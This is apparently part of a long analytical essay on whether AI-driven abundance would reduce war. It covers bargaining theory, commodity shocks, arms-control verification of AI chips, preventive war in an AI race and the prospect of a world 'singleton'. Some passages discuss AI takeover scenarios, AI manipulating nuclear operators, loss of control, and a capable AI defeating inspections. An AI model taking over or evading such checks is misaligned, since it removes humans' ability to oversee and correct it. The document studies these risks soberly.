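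The usual claim that trade brings peace combines two opposing effects. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig examined conflicts between 1950 and 2000. They found that two countries are less likely to fight if they trade a lot with each other, because they would lose that trade in a war. Trade with the rest of the world makes them more likely to fight, because a country with many suppliers loses less by fighting any one of them.

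Joint democracy has the best statistical support of the proposed causes of peace, and wealth by itself has the weakest. Wealth seems to make a neighbour's land less appealing, which matters because many conflicts are about land. But the evidence for this comes mostly from rich countries that were also democracies, traded heavily and belonged to the same alliances. Japan and West Germany went through all four changes within a generation of losing the Second World War, and no statistical method can reliably show which one led to peace.

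### Civil wars, coffee and oil

The link between income and peace looks clearer for civil wars. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), James Fearon and David Laitin found that among countries between 1945 and 1999, $1,000 less in income per person was associated with 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. They attributed this to poor countries having weak police and armies and few roads into the countryside, which lets small bands of rebels survive, rather than to poverty itself driving people to rebel.

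Simeon Djankov and Marta Reynal-Querol objected in *Poverty and Civil War* (2010) that the comparison was between countries with different histories. When they compared each country with itself at other times, the link between income and civil war disappeared. Sweden is richer and more peaceful than Chad, but that doesn't show that Chad would become peaceful if its income rose.

A better method is to find changes in income that a country didn't cause itself. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas did this for Colombia in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013). World prices for coffee and oil, the country's two largest exports, rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with its civil war. Dube and Vargas compared districts that produced a lot of either with districts that produced little. Violence rose more in the coffee districts when the price of coffee collapsed in the late 1990s,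 and more in the oil districts when the price of oil went up.

The difference lies in who gets the money. Growing coffee takes many workers, so a good price raises wages, and a farm worker with a decent wage has more to lose by joining an armed group. Oil needs few workers, so a high price mostly adds to the budgets of companies and local governments, and armed groups can take a share by extortion or by controlling those governments.

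Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman then looked for these effects across the developing world. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (2014), they found that changes in export prices had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the changes were large and the country was already at high risk. But rising prices seemed to make existing wars a little shorter and less deadly. They suspected that earlier studies had found stronger effects partly because journals prefer to publish striking results.

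*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2021), by Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin, is the most thorough comparison so far and reconciles much of this evidence. Across the 46 natural experiments it pooled, price changes made no difference to conflict on average, as Bazzi and Blattman had found, because opposing effects cancelled out. Higher prices for labour-intensive crops reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people can dig up by hand and carry away increased it.

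Income from advanced AI would probably resemble oil income more than coffee income, because a data centre needs very few workers and its profits go to whoever owns or taxes it. So a country could become much richer without giving its young men a better reason to stay out of an armed group, unless the government shared the money. However, rebels can tap a pipeline or sell stolen diamonds, but they would struggle to sell the output of a captured data centre. They could still fight for control of the government that collects the revenue.

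### Why growth from AI could be different

All of these studies describe economies that normally grow by a few per cent a year. A country growing at 3.5% a year needs about 47 years to become five times richer, while one growing at 15%, the middle of the range Amodei has suggested, needs less than 12. If states are most warlike in the middle of their development, faster growth would take each of them through that stage sooner, but many more states might be in it at once. The data don't show which effect would matter more.

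Wealth would also arrive before much else had time to change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that technology can speed up while people and institutions don't. They compare this with living through the last hundred years of invention while awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. Western Europe had decades after 1945 to build courts, alliances and habits of cooperation as it grew richer. A region that became rich in ten years might have money and weapons without any of these.

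AI could even undo one of the conditions that went with peace, countries' dependence on trade with one another. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, and cheap solar power replaces imported fuel. Each country can then supply itself, and some choose to do so even where trade would be more efficient, because they value their independence. They come to see one another as expendable. Threats to cut off trade become less effective, and governments prepare for war, which leads others to do the same. Critch and Tsimerman present this as possible and don't estimate how likely it is, but the findings of Martin, Mayer and Thoenig make the first step plausible, because a state that needs nothing from its neighbour has less to lose by attacking it.

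Even so, dependence on trade has never guaranteed peace. Norman Angell argued before 1914 that commerce made conquest pointless, and the great powers went to war anyway. Dependence can also push a state into war. In 1941 the United States organised an oil embargo against Japan, which had invaded China. Lebow writes that Japanese leaders grew increasingly desperate, and that many were convinced they had to fight before it was too late. If Japan had been able to make its own fuel, it would have had less reason to attack Pearl Harbor, but also less reason to leave China.

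## Could AI help states settle disputes without fighting?

Neither wealth nor trade has reliably kept states from fighting, but some writers hope that AI could help states reach and keep agreements even when they want incompatible things. Whether this could work depends on why agreements fail today. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the standard account, starts from the fact that both sides lose lives and resources in a war. However the war ends, both would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand without fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides missed a settlement that both would have preferred. The lack of a world government to stop attacks doesn't explain this by itself, and neither does a state's expectation that it will gain more than it loses.

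### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war and taking all of it, and the war would do damage worth 10 to each side. On average, A would get 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and B would get 40 − 10 = 30. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50 to war, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 30, which means giving A less than 70. Any division in which A gets between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both. These settlements form the bargaining range, and its width of 20 equals the total damage the war would do to the two sides.

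The range is wider if the two sides dislike gambling. With the square-root utility used earlier to test Drexler's argument, it would run from 36 to 84 even if war cost nothing.

Now suppose abundance makes the prize worth 1000, while war still costs each side 10. The range runs from 590 to 610, which is still 20 wide but only 2% of the prize. The two sides could still settle if they knew the true odds, but each may overrate its own chances. When the prize is 100, a deal is possible as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 120%. For example, A could put its chance at 65% and B could put its own at 50%. When the prize is 1000, the limit falls to 102%.

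| Prize | Cost of war to each side | Range (what A gets) | Width as share of prize | Joint overconfidence that rules out a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 to 70 | 20% | over 20 points |
| 1000 | 10 | 590 to 610 | 2% | over 2 points |
| 1000 | 100 | 500 to 700 | 20% | over 20 points |
| 1000 | 300 | 300 to 900 | 60% | over 60 points |

In this model, a richer world is safer only if the losses from war grow faster than the value of what is in dispute. Drexler expects something like this because he assumes a war would wreck the growth itself. But AI could also reduce the losses from war. Robots that replaced soldiers would save lives, and deaths are a large part of what a government loses in a war.

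### Secrets and bluffs

Fearon gives three reasons why even rational leaders might fail to settle a dispute: they hide what they know, they can't trust each other to keep a deal, or they can't divide what they both want.

Leaders know more than their rivals do about their own forces and about how much they are willing to sacrifice. Rivals discount what leaders say about either, because a state that doesn't want to fight gains by pretending that it does. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. To be believed, a leader has to do something that a bluffer wouldn't dare do, such as mobilising troops, and that can bring on the war.

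Telling a rival the truth about military strength and plans can also be dangerous. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better spies, and it knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without giving away the plan.

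Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, hopes advanced AI would reduce such misjudgements. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND, 2025), she suggests that governments and companies build separate simulation systems with common rules for inputs, testing and output. Leaders on both sides could then see similar forecasts of how, say, a blockade might escalate. So far researchers have tried language models only on invented crises, which is very different from forecasting a real one.

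Two governments with the same facts can still disagree about their relative strength, because war is complicated or because they believe their own propaganda. Better forecasts could correct errors from either source, but they can't do much when the governments disagree because each has secrets, since each would give its secrets only to its own system.

It isn't clear which kind of disagreement is more common. If secrets were the main problem, leaders who faced a stubborn rival in a crisis should sometimes have concluded that its army was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this. He suggested that the limits of human reasoning might matter more here than secrets. If so, AI could help more than the rest of his theory implies.

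AI would also give states something new to misjudge. Rendall and colleagues point out that it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its computers. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a war between people and AI systems, and lists the difficulty of measuring AI among the main reasons bargaining could fail. Two states that relied on AI would have the same difficulty with each other. Kreps concedes that developers can copy code, hide it or disclose only part of it, so a state that is open about its AI while its rival is secretive may end up worse off. AI that helps one state spot bluffs could also help its rival bluff more convincingly, and nobody knows which ability will improve faster.

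*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that states could avoid the danger of disclosure by negotiating through AI delegates. Each state would tell its delegate its secrets, and the two delegates would negotiate, report the agreed deal and delete everything else. Had such delegates existed in 1904, Japan's could have explained its war plan to Russia's without the tsar's generals seeing it.

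This would make honesty safer, but Japan could still have told its delegate about regiments that didn't exist. The delegates would need independent evidence about both armies, and both governments would have to be sure that the computer kept no copy of the conversation. (Researchers have used language models to mediate between citizens who disagree, but those citizens were not hiding troop numbers.)

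Some AI chips, including NVIDIA's H100, already provide part of the necessary hardware. They can run a program in a protected area that shields the data from outsiders and can help prove what ran there. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this protection does not yet cover work spread across several chips, which the largest models require, and that it needs more research before regulators or treaty inspectors could rely on it.

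### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. These states have a commitment problem. A deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them will later be able and tempted to break it. This can lead to war even if neither side has any secrets.

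States are in this position when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A and B are again disputing a prize of 100, but A's chance of winning is 75% if it attacks first and 45% if B does. A now needs at least 65 to leave B alone, and B needs at least 45 to leave A alone. Together they need 110, which is more than the whole prize. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often big enough to rule out every deal, but even a smaller one narrows the range of deals both would accept.

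The same problem arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. A state rapidly growing stronger has similar trouble convincing others that it will show restraint later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could enforce agreements between states. Two countries could program their automated forces to obey a treaty and let each other verify this, or a third party could run "treaty bots" to enforce it. Stalin might then have acquired the islands he wanted from Finland and armed them with guns programmed not to fire on Finland.

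Finland would have had to check that the guns were running the program its inspectors had approved, that the program would behave as promised in a real war, that nobody in Moscow could override it, and that Stalin had no other guns. A single inspection would not be enough, because a government can replace software the next day. Predicting the program's behaviour is also an unsolved problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that methods for examining the inner workings of AI do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive. No state in 2026 could bind its armed forces in this way.

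If the technology did work, states could use it to make threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention irrevocable commitments to retaliate for an attack that uses weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would do the state great harm. In the original example, A could bind its forces to attack unless it gets 69. B would give in, because the remaining 31 is better than the 30 it expects from war. But B could also bind its forces to fight rather than give A more than 51. If both did this at the same time, neither could back down, and they would go to war even though both would have preferred many of the possible settlements. Each would therefore have a reason to commit first, before it had learned much about the other.

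### Monitoring an agreement

An agreement is easier to trust if each side can see whether the other is keeping it. Rendall and colleagues write that advanced AI might help monitor arms control. They also report fears that it could help a state find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The two uses are hard to separate, because a system that can count a rival's mobile launchers can probably also locate them for an attack.

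AI itself is much harder to monitor than missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI, and the same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army.

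Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND volume, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspections close enough to tell civilian from military use could also reveal a country's military and commercial secrets. An inspector at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learns little about the country's other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry distinguishing marks, such as special hardware or a digital watermark. This would make honest members' military AI easier to identify, but inspectors would still have to search for unmarked military systems.

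Computer scientists are working on the narrower problem of checking how a country uses its AI chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current feeding an NVIDIA H200 chip while it trained AI, ran finished models or did unrelated work. Some of the training was hidden inside work declared as running a model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for monitoring a data centre's external connection, with the aim of proving that no undeclared work took place. It doesn't address whether the declared work is allowed.

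Both methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for enforcing agreements on AI and concluded that enforcement would fail first with hidden chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because very few companies can make them, and inspectors can cut the power to a known site as a last resort.

Finding existing chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, looking only for large sites, has located facilities with 15% of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips. It has traced many more to a company, but between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips,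 more of the sites where such systems can be built will be small enough to hide.

A country could also use AI to defeat the inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand a highly capable AI adversary. So as of 2026, some components of a monitoring system exist, but there is no system that rivals could rely on. Even a good one would only verify what computers were doing and would not force anyone to obey.

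### Prizes that cannot be divided

Fearon finds his third reason, a prize that the sides can't split, less convincing than the others. States can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done for construction contracts. If A and B disputed a shrine worth 100 to each, a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of getting it would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than war.

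MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI diplomats could broker deals that human negotiators miss because they can handle only so much information. An AI diplomat might find a way to trade access to a shrine for water rights and lower tariffs, and abundance would provide more money for compensation. But a shortage of ideas is rarely the main obstacle. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne. The candidates could have taken turns, but Fearon points out that this would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. He thinks that when a prize can't be divided, domestic politics is usually the reason, and an ingenious negotiator can't change what a public will accept.

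A lottery also brings back the commitment problem, because the loser would have nothing and could still expect 50 from a war if it were A, or 30 if it were B. Forces bound to respect the result would therefore do more for peace here than a better negotiator.

### Causes outside the model

Fearon deliberately left out leaders who profit from a war while others bear its costs. Suppose A's leader bears none of the cost of 10 and expects to gain 15 personally from a war. He will then want at least 75 to keep the peace, but B will not give more than 70. An AI negotiator working for him could not find a deal, because no deal would be acceptable to both sides. Elections may not solve this. *A model of conflict and leadership* concludes that the wish to be re-elected can make leaders more hawkish than is good for their country.

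Ideology can also remove the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. The argument that such a range exists assumes that leaders would rather have a fair share for certain than gamble everything on a war, and Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception. *What Sustains Wars* discusses the limits of explaining war through rational calculation and material power, and emphasises the will to fight. If a movement regards any compromise as betrayal, better information about its chances of winning may not change what it does.

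Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, writes that major wars also owe much to "clever leaders with access to reasonably good information making poor decisions". He doubts that AI will fix this. He also expects even advanced AI to struggle to predict when states will go to war, because so many factors matter and there are few past wars to learn from.

Chance may limit such predictions further. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, AI could make wars rarer by exposing some bluffs and correcting some errors, but it would be very hard to identify any war it had prevented.

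## Could the race to abundance itself bring war, or peace by domination?

Commitment problems could be at their worst in the years before abundance arrives. Hassabis and Drexler describe a world in which everyone has become rich, but countries would probably not reach that point at the same time. A state that expected its rival to pull far ahead might start a preventive war, attacking while it still had a chance of winning, even if it would have been safe once abundance arrived.

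### Fighting before it is too late

Suppose A and B have to divide a prize of 100 in each of ten rounds. A has a 60% chance of winning a war in the first round but only a 30% chance from the second round onwards, because B will have better AI by then. A war reduces each side's total by 10, once, and the winner takes the whole prize in every remaining round.

If A fights at once, it can expect 60% of 1000, minus 10, which is 590. If it keeps the peace, B can give it at most 100 in the first round. B could expect 630 − 10 = 620 from fighting for the other nine rounds, so it will not accept less, which leaves 280 for A. The best peaceful deal that B can be relied on to keep is therefore worth 380 to A, which is less than 590, so A attacks.

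B would be willing to promise A more. Both sides would prefer a total of 600 for A to war, since B expects only 390 from fighting in the first round. But B would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong, and A knows this. With these numbers, A would attack if its chance of winning would fall below about 53% in the later rounds, so the chance doesn't have to fall by half.

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter.

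| Assumptions | A fights now | Best reliable peace for A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 590 | 380 | War |
| A's chance falls by 3 points each round | 590 | 623 | Peace |
| The prize is 1000 in every round after the first | 5450 | 2810 | War |
| War costs each side 150 | 450 | 520 | Peace |
| War costs each side 150 now, but B could later win for certain at no cost | 450 | 100 | War |

A slow decline is safe because B can compensate A for each small loss as it happens. Abundance makes the original problem worse because the later rounds, in which A will be weak, are now worth far more. This conclusion assumes that war leaves the growth intact and that each side values every unit of wealth equally. Drexler assumed neither, so he found that the prospect of growth restrains people. But his argument also depends on the growth coming in one large step, and if one side will take that step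 first, the other has the most reason to attack beforehand.

### How a small lead could become a large one

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy model of how a lead could grow. They suppose that the rate of growth itself keeps rising, as it might if AI and robots built more AI and robots. One version makes the size of an economy e^(t²), where *t* is time in arbitrary units. A second economy follows exactly the same curve but started one unit earlier, so its size is e^((t+1)²). Dividing one by the other gives

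leader ÷ follower = e^(2t+1).

The leader is about 20 times as large as the follower when *t* is 1 and about 150 times as large when *t* is 2. The gap widens even though the follower makes no mistakes and its own economy grows twentyfold over that interval. If both had grown at the same steady exponential rate, the leader would have stayed about 2.7 times as large.

In this model, both countries reach abundance, but one still ends up at the other's mercy. Slower versions of this have happened. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the American economy had grown half as fast between 1950 and 2020, it would now be about the size of Germany's. But America's actual growth was spread over seventy years, which gave other countries plenty of time to adjust.

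The model leaves out copying. Followers usually grow faster than leaders did at the same stage, because they can buy, imitate or steal what the leaders had to invent. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spying would make any lead in AI short-lived too. A larger economy also doesn't guarantee victory, especially against a country with nuclear weapons.

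### How a race could start a war

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does. That argument assumes that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage that even nuclear weapons could not offset, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have good reason to attack it.

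Katzke and Futerman identify three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and doubt all of them. China might not realize what is at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to either. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would be visible in its electricity use and chip orders. Or China might think it was winning, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. The United States would also lose its lead if China could steal the research, yet preventing the theft would give China more reason to use force.

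None of this shows that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman take that assumption from the people they criticise. Someone who rejects it has less reason either to fear a race or to join one.

China could begin with sabotage rather than missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can already deter one another by threatening it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals could use cyberattacks to corrupt the training of its models or, at worst, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. In the worked example, this would give A an easy way to stop its chances from falling, so it would not need to choose between war now and weakness later.

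Katzke and Futerman think that the same option could make war more likely, because a government may try a limited strike, believing the war will stay limited. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other without nuclear weapons. It adds that neither country's spies would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. This last objection seems the most damaging, since a deterrent works only if the other side knows what will trigger it.

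Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It is somewhat reassuring that the United States attacked neither country, even though both went on to build large arsenals.

A race could also lead to a war that nobody planned. Rendall and colleagues worry that faster weapons will leave leaders less time to think, which may tempt a state that is falling behind to let machines decide when to launch its nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. An enemy could still manipulate even the best AI systems, and a system short of superintelligence might miss something a human officer would grasp at once.

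*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) traces how civil wars and wars between lesser states could draw in the great powers. It breaks the risk into four factors and multiplies them: how often small wars occur, how often great powers back opposite sides, how often that leads to escalation, and how often efforts to de-escalate fail. No small war during the Cold War led to a war between the superpowers. The paper attributes this to crisis management that was good, though sometimes barely adequate, and that relied on leaders having hours to decide.

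The last factor deserves the most attention. For illustration, if great powers calm 99 out of 100 such crises and AI reduces this to 98, the risk of a great-power war doubles even if the number of small wars stays the same. Small wars also let armies test AI weapons and show rivals what they lack, which speeds up the race. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that more small wars would probably make a great-power war more likely, but they do not estimate how much. They cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946.

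### Reasons to expect calm

Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. In the first version of the worked example, A should attack only if it thinks B's project has at least a 22% chance of working, because the best peaceful deal is worth 650 to A if its chances never fall. But this disbelief is already weakening. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

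Nuclear weapons give leaders a reason for restraint even if they do believe in it. Fearon, whose theory of bargaining explains preventive war, argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in the 2025 RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, that advanced AI will not overturn mutual vulnerability. Each nuclear power would still be able to devastate the other after suffering a first strike. He worries more that AI could help many more groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, or weaken social cohesion. If he is right, a country could become 150 times as rich as its rival and still not dare to attack it, so the poorer country would have little reason to strike first.

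Amodei is less sure, and suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

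The last two rows of the table show this disagreement. A keeps the peace if war is costly for both sides and will remain so, but fights if it expects B to escape the cost later. In that case A would fight at any cost below 500, which is half of everything the two sides have to divide. The danger exists even if A's expectation is wrong. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about crises, in which even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to shoot.

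Progress may also be gradual enough for rivals to adapt. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon among the sceptics who point out that even a brilliant design must be procured and produced before an army can use it. Kreps argues for reaching advanced AI quickly, because she thinks most of the danger lies in the long, uncertain period before it arrives, when governments are most likely to misjudge each other. A shorter wait would leave less time for misjudgement, but it would also make the shift in power more sudden, and sudden shifts are the kind that make preventive war worthwhile.

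It isn't clear that the United States and China are racing. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States has also allowed sales of some advanced chips to China, which would be odd for a country in an all-out race. But if American leaders keep saying there is a race, China may decide that it has to join.

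Katzke and Futerman think that two informed governments could avoid the race. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each government prefers to hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. In their illustration, each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government does better by holding back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too.

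The conclusion depends mostly on the figures chosen, however. If racing alone were worth 9, each side would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this could happen. An American government might see a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers both outcomes fatal, it will go ahead.

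### Peace because nobody can fight back

War between states could also end if one side became too strong for anyone to fight. Amodei set out such a plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, develop powerful AI quickly, and delay its adversaries by denying them chips and the equipment to make them. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" as a threat, and offer to share the benefits of AI with every country that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off taking the same deal. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies without an equal rival.

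The coalition is in the same position as B in the worked example. It promises generous treatment later, when nobody will be able to hold it to its word, and it announces that it intends to become unbeatable. Katzke and Futerman note that such statements give China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security. The coalition could make its offer more believable by handing over things that it couldn't take back. But chips and data centres are among the best things to hand over, and Amodei wants to keep them from China.

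Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a similar course in 2024. The United States would gain a clear lead, use part of it to make AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not start a preventive war in the meantime. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting, or disarm it and overthrow its government with tolerable losses.

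Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, rejects the coalition strategy for another reason. He calls it a "suicide race" because both sides would cut corners on safety and whoever finished first would probably lose control of what it had built. He wants each country to permit only AI that it can control, which he thinks could enrich both the United States and China by a far greater factor than dominating the world would. His argument resembles Drexler's point about growth and shares, but it requires both countries to believe that AI they can control will deliver most of the wealth.

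The coalition's peace would protect countries from invasion by its enemies, but not necessarily by the coalition itself. Current Affairs criticises a "shockingly simplistic view of international relations", in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies, and points out that the American military answers to whoever is president. Amodei recognises part of this danger. He says democracies should use AI for defence in all ways except those that would make them more like their adversaries, and he worries that a handful of people could command a drone army and turn it on their own country. But such limits would protect the coalition's citizens better than they would protect foreigners, who have no vote in it.

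A country might also come to dominate without threatening anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one that is first to mine asteroids and collect solar energy in space. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's output, so industry in space could eventually far outgrow industry on Earth. Such a country could become overwhelmingly powerful without attacking other countries or making them poorer. This would remain peaceful only if other countries didn't intervene. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like international law to forbid such grabs, so that other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could, but intervening might mean fighting.

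These paths could lead to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to its position. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or an AI, and it could treat people well or badly. A singleton would end interstate war partly by definition, because fighting inside a single world state would count as civil war.

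If the singleton were an AI, its makers would have to install it over the objections of everyone who wanted humans to stay in charge. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, argues that people who look forward to an AI-run world haven't thought hard about this transition. Torres claims that practically nobody wants AI to take over and doubts that better explanations would change their minds. Torres cites no survey to support this claim, but the transition would be dangerous even if only one nuclear power refused to accept AI rule.

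States could instead create a world government by agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that rapid technological change might push the major powers towards stronger global institutions, to manage new dangers and prevent races. This is the only one of the three routes that doesn't depend on some states becoming helpless, but each state would have to give up its means of defence while others still had theirs. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority and offered to give up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the plan failed. Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI to meet some of the same obstacles.

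A government formed by consent could later lose it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that its constitution might last for an extremely long time, because no other states would compete with it and AI officials could carry out the founders' wishes long after the founders had died. A mistake in the text, or a majority's contempt for some minority, could last just as long. The founders could let members leave with their weapons, which would make joining much safer but would leave war possible. Forbidding members to leave would make the peace more secure, but it would also make any injustice under that government harder to end.

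## Would abundance make governments answer to their people more, or less?

People need some way to remove bad rulers, whether they live under a world government or a national one. Writers on AI disagree about whether abundance would make this easier. Both sides assume that machines will make a country very rich. Optimists expect richer, healthier and better educated people to demand democracy and hold on to it. Pessimists expect rulers who can live off machines to stop needing their people, and then to stop listening to them. Both could be right, since people may want democracy more while becoming less able to make a government do what they want.

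### Does wealth bring democracy?

Political scientists call the optimists' argument modernisation theory. In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that industry, cities, wealth and education grow together, and that democracy grows with them. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI inherently favours democracy, but in *Machines of Loving Grace* he argues that better mental health, wellbeing and education should promote it, because each is associated with weaker support for authoritarian leaders. He also thinks people want to express themselves once their other needs are met, though he calls the historical trend "very loose".

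Rich countries are mostly democracies. This could be because wealth brings dictatorships down, or only because it helps democracies survive once they exist. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) separated these effects by counting how often each kind of regime ended at each level of income in 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990.

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Democracies that ended | Dictatorships that ended |
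|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 9 in 72 years (12.5% a year) | 6 in 915 years (0.7%) |
| 1,001–2,000 | 14 in 245 (5.7%) | 18 in 727 (2.5%) |
| 2,001–4,000 | 12 in 334 (3.6%) | 11 in 476 (2.3%) |
| 4,001–6,000 | 3 in 220 (1.4%) | 11 in 200 (5.5%) |
| 6,001–7,000 | 1 in 121 (0.8%) | 2 in 32 (6.3%) |
| Over 7,000 | 0 in 619 (0%) | 1 in 30 (3.3%) |

The years are country-years, so ten countries observed for ten years count as 100 years. For comparison, US income in 1990 was about $18,000 on this scale.

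Democracies were clearly more likely to survive in wealthier countries. Wealth had a less regular effect on dictatorships, which fell more often as income rose to about $6,000 and less often above that, although the top income group is too small to draw much from. Singapore grew rich under one-party rule and remained under it.

Most rich countries could end up as democracies simply because democracies survive there, even if wealth does not make dictatorships more likely to fall. Suppose 2% of dictatorships fall each year at every level of income. If 12.5% of democracies also fall each year, as in the poorest countries, only 2 ÷ (2 + 12.5), or about 14%, of countries will be democracies in the long run. If democracies in rich countries never fall, the share there rises towards 100%.

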